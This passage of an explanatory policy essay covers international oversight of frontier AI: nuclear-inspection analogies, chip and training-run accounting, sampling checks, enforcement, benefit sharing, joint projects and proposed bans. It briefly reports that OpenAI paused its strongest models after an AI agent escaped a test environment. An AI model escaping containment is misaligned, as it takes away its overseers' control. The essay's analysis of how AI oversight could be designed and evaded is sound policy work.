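Next-word prediction is a poor way to compare AI with people, however. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models of the time predicted the next word better than people did. By that measure, AI passed human ability years before it could do most office work. A limit based on prediction scores would therefore require estimates of what models with each score can do, and those estimates could change whenever developers found a new way to use the same model. OpenAI would base the first limit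 on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the danger but harder to measure.

The nearest existing standards are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. China also has detailed requirements, and companies there must register public chatbots with the internet regulator before release. The regulator's tests focus heavily on forbidden political content. Cochrane fears officials would acquire this kind of power, and the tests do little to show whether a company could control a self-improving system.

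### OpenAI's plan for an inspection agency

The most ambitious proposal for checking AI developers is still OpenAI's, from May 2023. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, first called for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a project that many developers would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI's abilities grew each year.

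An authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would supervise any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt some of these measures voluntarily and that individual countries then require them.

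The authority would not require licenses or audits for companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold." It would focus on dangers to humanity's survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. These limits protect small companies and partly address the worry about censorship. But if the authority defined the threshold by computing power, increasingly dangerous systems would fall below it as algorithms improved.

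### What nuclear inspectors can do

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons tell the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium they have and where they keep it. Inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They compare what they find with the country's accounts. They aim to notice within a month if eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing. The agency does this in about 190 countries for roughly €150 million a year.

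Iraq showed that a country could account for its declared nuclear material and still hide an enrichment program. It had signed the treaty, and inspectors visited its research center at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same center. Inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

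The IAEA had been checking only what countries declared. In 1997, its board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which countries report much more, including their uranium mines and their production of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which can pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium years later.

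More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only where they choose. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because an AI agency with the same rules would have no right to inspect the United States or China, where companies build nearly all of the most capable systems.

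### Declaring chips and training runs

An AI agency would first need its own records of advanced chips and large training runs. Chipmakers would report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and data centers would report which chips they had. Developers would declare each large training run before it began, stating where it would take place and how much computation it would use.

The agency could then look for gaps. Suppose chipmakers report selling 5 million chips, data centers declare 4.9 million, and owners can prove that 50,000 have broken. That leaves 50,000 missing. A group of 10,000 could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days, so the missing chips could supply five secret projects of that size.

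This accounting is feasible partly because few companies make the best chips. Most are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. However, China is building its own chip industry, and millions of chips already in use were never accounted for in this way. The closest existing system is US export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips but do not track what buyers do with them.

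### Checking the declarations

Inspectors could learn a lot from a small sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

Oversight bodies would also need to know what each chip had been doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a record of the model they were training, in a form the owner could not alter. Developers would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to repeat small parts of it. If the repeated part did not match the chips' records, the developer's account would be false. Inspectors could do this inside the data center, so the company would not have to hand over its model.

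Sampling would find nothing if the secret project used undeclared chips. Iraq evaded the early inspections in a similar way, by keeping its weapons work undeclared. Inspectors would have to use satellite images, electricity records, customs data and tips from employees to look for hidden data centers. A site with 10,000 chips might draw 20 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, so a government could hide it among other industry. A site with a million chips would be much harder to hide.

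Once training is over, the model itself is almost impossible to track.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Countries with reactors and processing plants | A few companies | Anyone with enough chips and skill |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, as often as they like |
| What gives it away | Radiation and traces on surfaces | Sales records, electricity use and heat | Almost nothing |
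| Ordinary uses | Few | Very many | Very many |
| Amount that matters | 8 kilograms | About 10,000 for 10^25 operations in 12 days | One copy |

A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card. Inspectors would therefore have to focus on chips and training, before there was a finished model to copy. Their job would get harder as algorithms improved, because a secret project would need fewer chips and could hide them in many more places.

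Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems right for the largest projects, which need huge, visible data centers, but inspection could probably only delay smaller ones.

### Responding to a violation

The IAEA cannot punish a country. If its board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a response, so the United States and China could each block Council action over their own AI projects.

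An AI agency would also have less time to act. Even if it noticed a violation within a month, as the IAEA aims to do with plutonium, a 12-day training run would already be over. Suppliers could refuse to sell the offender more chips, but the chips it already had would keep working for years. Chips that stopped working unless an authority renewed their permission would allow a much faster response. They would also give whoever controlled the permissions, or stole them, power over a large part of the world's computing.

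Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of penalty in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards, and members would refuse to trade with uncertified countries in AI products and the inputs to make them. Aviation works somewhat like this. If US officials find that another country doesn't meet international safety standards, that country's airlines cannot add new flights to the United States. The penalty would not require a Security Council vote. It would work best against small countries, because few governments could do without American or Chinese AI.

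In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported part of this program in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI passed certain capability thresholds. They did not propose giving it any power to punish. The leaders of the United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

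### How OpenAI's position changed

CAISI, the American evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 paper, would have much less authority than the international agency OpenAI imagined in 2023. Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Understaffing would therefore not delay releases, but it would leave people unprotected, and companies that disliked CAISI would have a reason to lobby against its budget.

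The proposal would still be stronger than what exists. Companies would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded, pay for an independent audit every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI also wants enforceable penalties for companies that fail to meet these duties. On international oversight, it suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could develop shared methods and eventually help governments check whether other governments are keeping their promises.

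OpenAI proposes that Congress override state laws on the same risks once a federal system is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that overriding state law is quick, while creating tests and training assessors takes years. If Congress overrode state laws and set up the federal system in one act, the state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

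Critics also doubt OpenAI's sincerity. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) contrasts the company's support for audits with its opposition to SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed. This record is a reason to watch what OpenAI supports when lawmakers write a binding text. It doesn't settle whether the present proposal is sound, because a company can have good reasons to support one bill and oppose another.

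OpenAI's more recent statements are closer to its 2023 position. It now says it will argue for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. According to Constantin, the company says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, at "a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. That disadvantage gives companies a reason to want common rules, but OpenAI has not said which body should enforce them.

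### Enforcing the rules that exist

The EU has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models, since it can restrict their sale as well as fine developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. It relies on smaller penalties than the EU's. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is about what OpenAI and Anthropic together took in every five minutes at their July revenue rate.

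New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator. OpenAI considers Illinois's SB 315 part of the same emerging consensus. But in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Some people would rather rely on existing regulators and courts, which have a large advantage over the AI institutes because companies can't decline to cooperate with them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives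 later that month.

The FTC did not need a new AI law for this because it can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked when its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could pursue it. The agency can also obtain lasting changes. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and accepted 20 years of stricter supervision.

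State governments are using similar powers. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, courts could order OpenAI to pay and to change ChatGPT, and the evidence could help lawmakers write better rules.

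These cases also show the limits of existing law. They concern products that people have already used and harms that have allegedly already happened, whereas a company that used a superintelligence only for its own research might have no customers to deceive. Consumer law doesn't limit how fast AI may improve itself, and documents the FTC collects in an investigation usually stay confidential, so other countries would learn little from them. Existing regulators are well suited to today's chatbots and could supplement an AI inspectorate, but they would be a weak defense against a danger that began inside a laboratory.

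### Sharing the benefits

Supporting people who lose their income to AI is the job of finance ministries, tax offices and welfare agencies, not of the bodies that test AI. Few of these ministries and agencies have plans for a collapse in wages.

OpenAI published a separate set of economic ideas in April. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, taxes that rely more on capital, and support that expands automatically when disruption passes a set level. OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and it has not committed to paying for them.

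Sharing income between countries would be harder, because Kenya's government cannot tax a company that earns its profits in California. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause" in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away a growing share of its profits if those profits reached a large fraction of the world's output. The promise costs little today because the company will probably never earn that much. But the clause would bind only companies that chose to sign it, and those expecting the largest profits would have the most reason not to sign.

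A fund that shared AI companies' revenue with everyone in the world would pay out little at first. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, and 1% of that would come to about 12 cents per person. If the revenue of leading AI companies reached $6 trillion, 1% would come to about $7 per person. A fund could therefore start cheaply, but it would need much more than 1% to replace anyone's wages.

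The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, which has given them a reason to accept inspections. China has made a similar appeal for AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasizes access to AI more than inspection. That may attract developing countries, but the proposal leaves open whether China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

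### A joint international project

Governments could build superintelligence together instead of inspecting many developers. In 1962, Good imagined a single machine under the United Nations, and OpenAI mentioned the option of a joint project in 2023. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more detailed version that same year, in which one international consortium would do all of the most advanced AI research and every other developer would stop doing it.

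A single project would remove the race between developers, so nobody would have to skip a safety test for fear of losing. It could also give each member an agreed share of the benefits. But governments would still have to make sure no other project existed, which would require the same chip accounting and searches for hidden sites that an inspection agency would need.

Rivals sometimes work together. The United States, China, Russia, the EU and others are jointly building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They signed the agreement in 2006 and now plan to start research in 2034, which would be too slow if superintelligence were a few years away. The scale of spending is another obstacle. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, while Cochrane suggests that a company may spend $100 billion on one model.

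Joint projects can also spread the technology they are meant to control. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program. A scientist at an AI consortium could take the finished AI system as well as its designs.

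The strongest objection to a joint project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only superintelligence would need outside control more than any company does today, and no rival project would exist to fall back on. A joint project makes most sense if a race would almost certainly end in disaster and members can build a voting system that no single government could capture.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

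Other campaigners want a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

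Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". The AI Security Institute's letter strengthens this case. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, an inspector has no test that a superintelligence could pass, and the only sensible answer is to refuse permission.

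OpenAI argued against this kind of proposal in 2023, saying that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, which might not work. That is a fair warning, but it also applies to the inspection agency OpenAI proposed, which would have to find hidden projects too. The two positions are even closer now that Altman and Brockman say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it. They would still continue toward each new limit and stop if the safeguards were inadequate, while Miotti would have governments forbid the final step in advance.

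A ban on superintelligence would have to define what it prohibits. Nobody can tell beforehand exactly which training run will produce a superintelligence, so the ban would need to cover weaker systems too, as a margin for error. A wide margin could block AI that would have discovered new medicines, while a narrow one might let a company build a superintelligence by accident.

Past weapons bans show why inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, went on to run a huge secret program. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, which by 2023 had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Even so, inspectors did not find all the weapons that Syria kept secret. Without inspectors, a ban on superintelligence would probably restrain only the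 developers who were already careful.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to produce an agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
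- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third aim comes closest to oversight. Burnham has not said whether experts would have a legal right of entry or need an invitation, and he has proposed no penalty for companies that turn them away. He has offered the AI Security Institute's help to other countries. The government has also promised £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defense and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but has not said how much would go to testing. A new Cabinet committee under Burnham will deal with AI's opportunities and its safety. None of the four aims covers wages or ownership.

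*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better setting than a meeting of countries that already agree. But their support is uncertain. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that when other leaders asked for stronger safeguards at the UN in September, President Trump was promoting what he called "Super Intelligence".

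The G20 cannot make binding law, but it has created a useful institution before. At a London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules and publishes reports on how well members follow them. The board cannot punish anyone, but it could rely on national banking regulators that already had the right to examine banks' books. Most countries have no regulator with an equivalent right to inspect AI laboratories.

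The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments could adopt them without a new treaty, but someone in each country would still need the legal right to check whether developers followed them.
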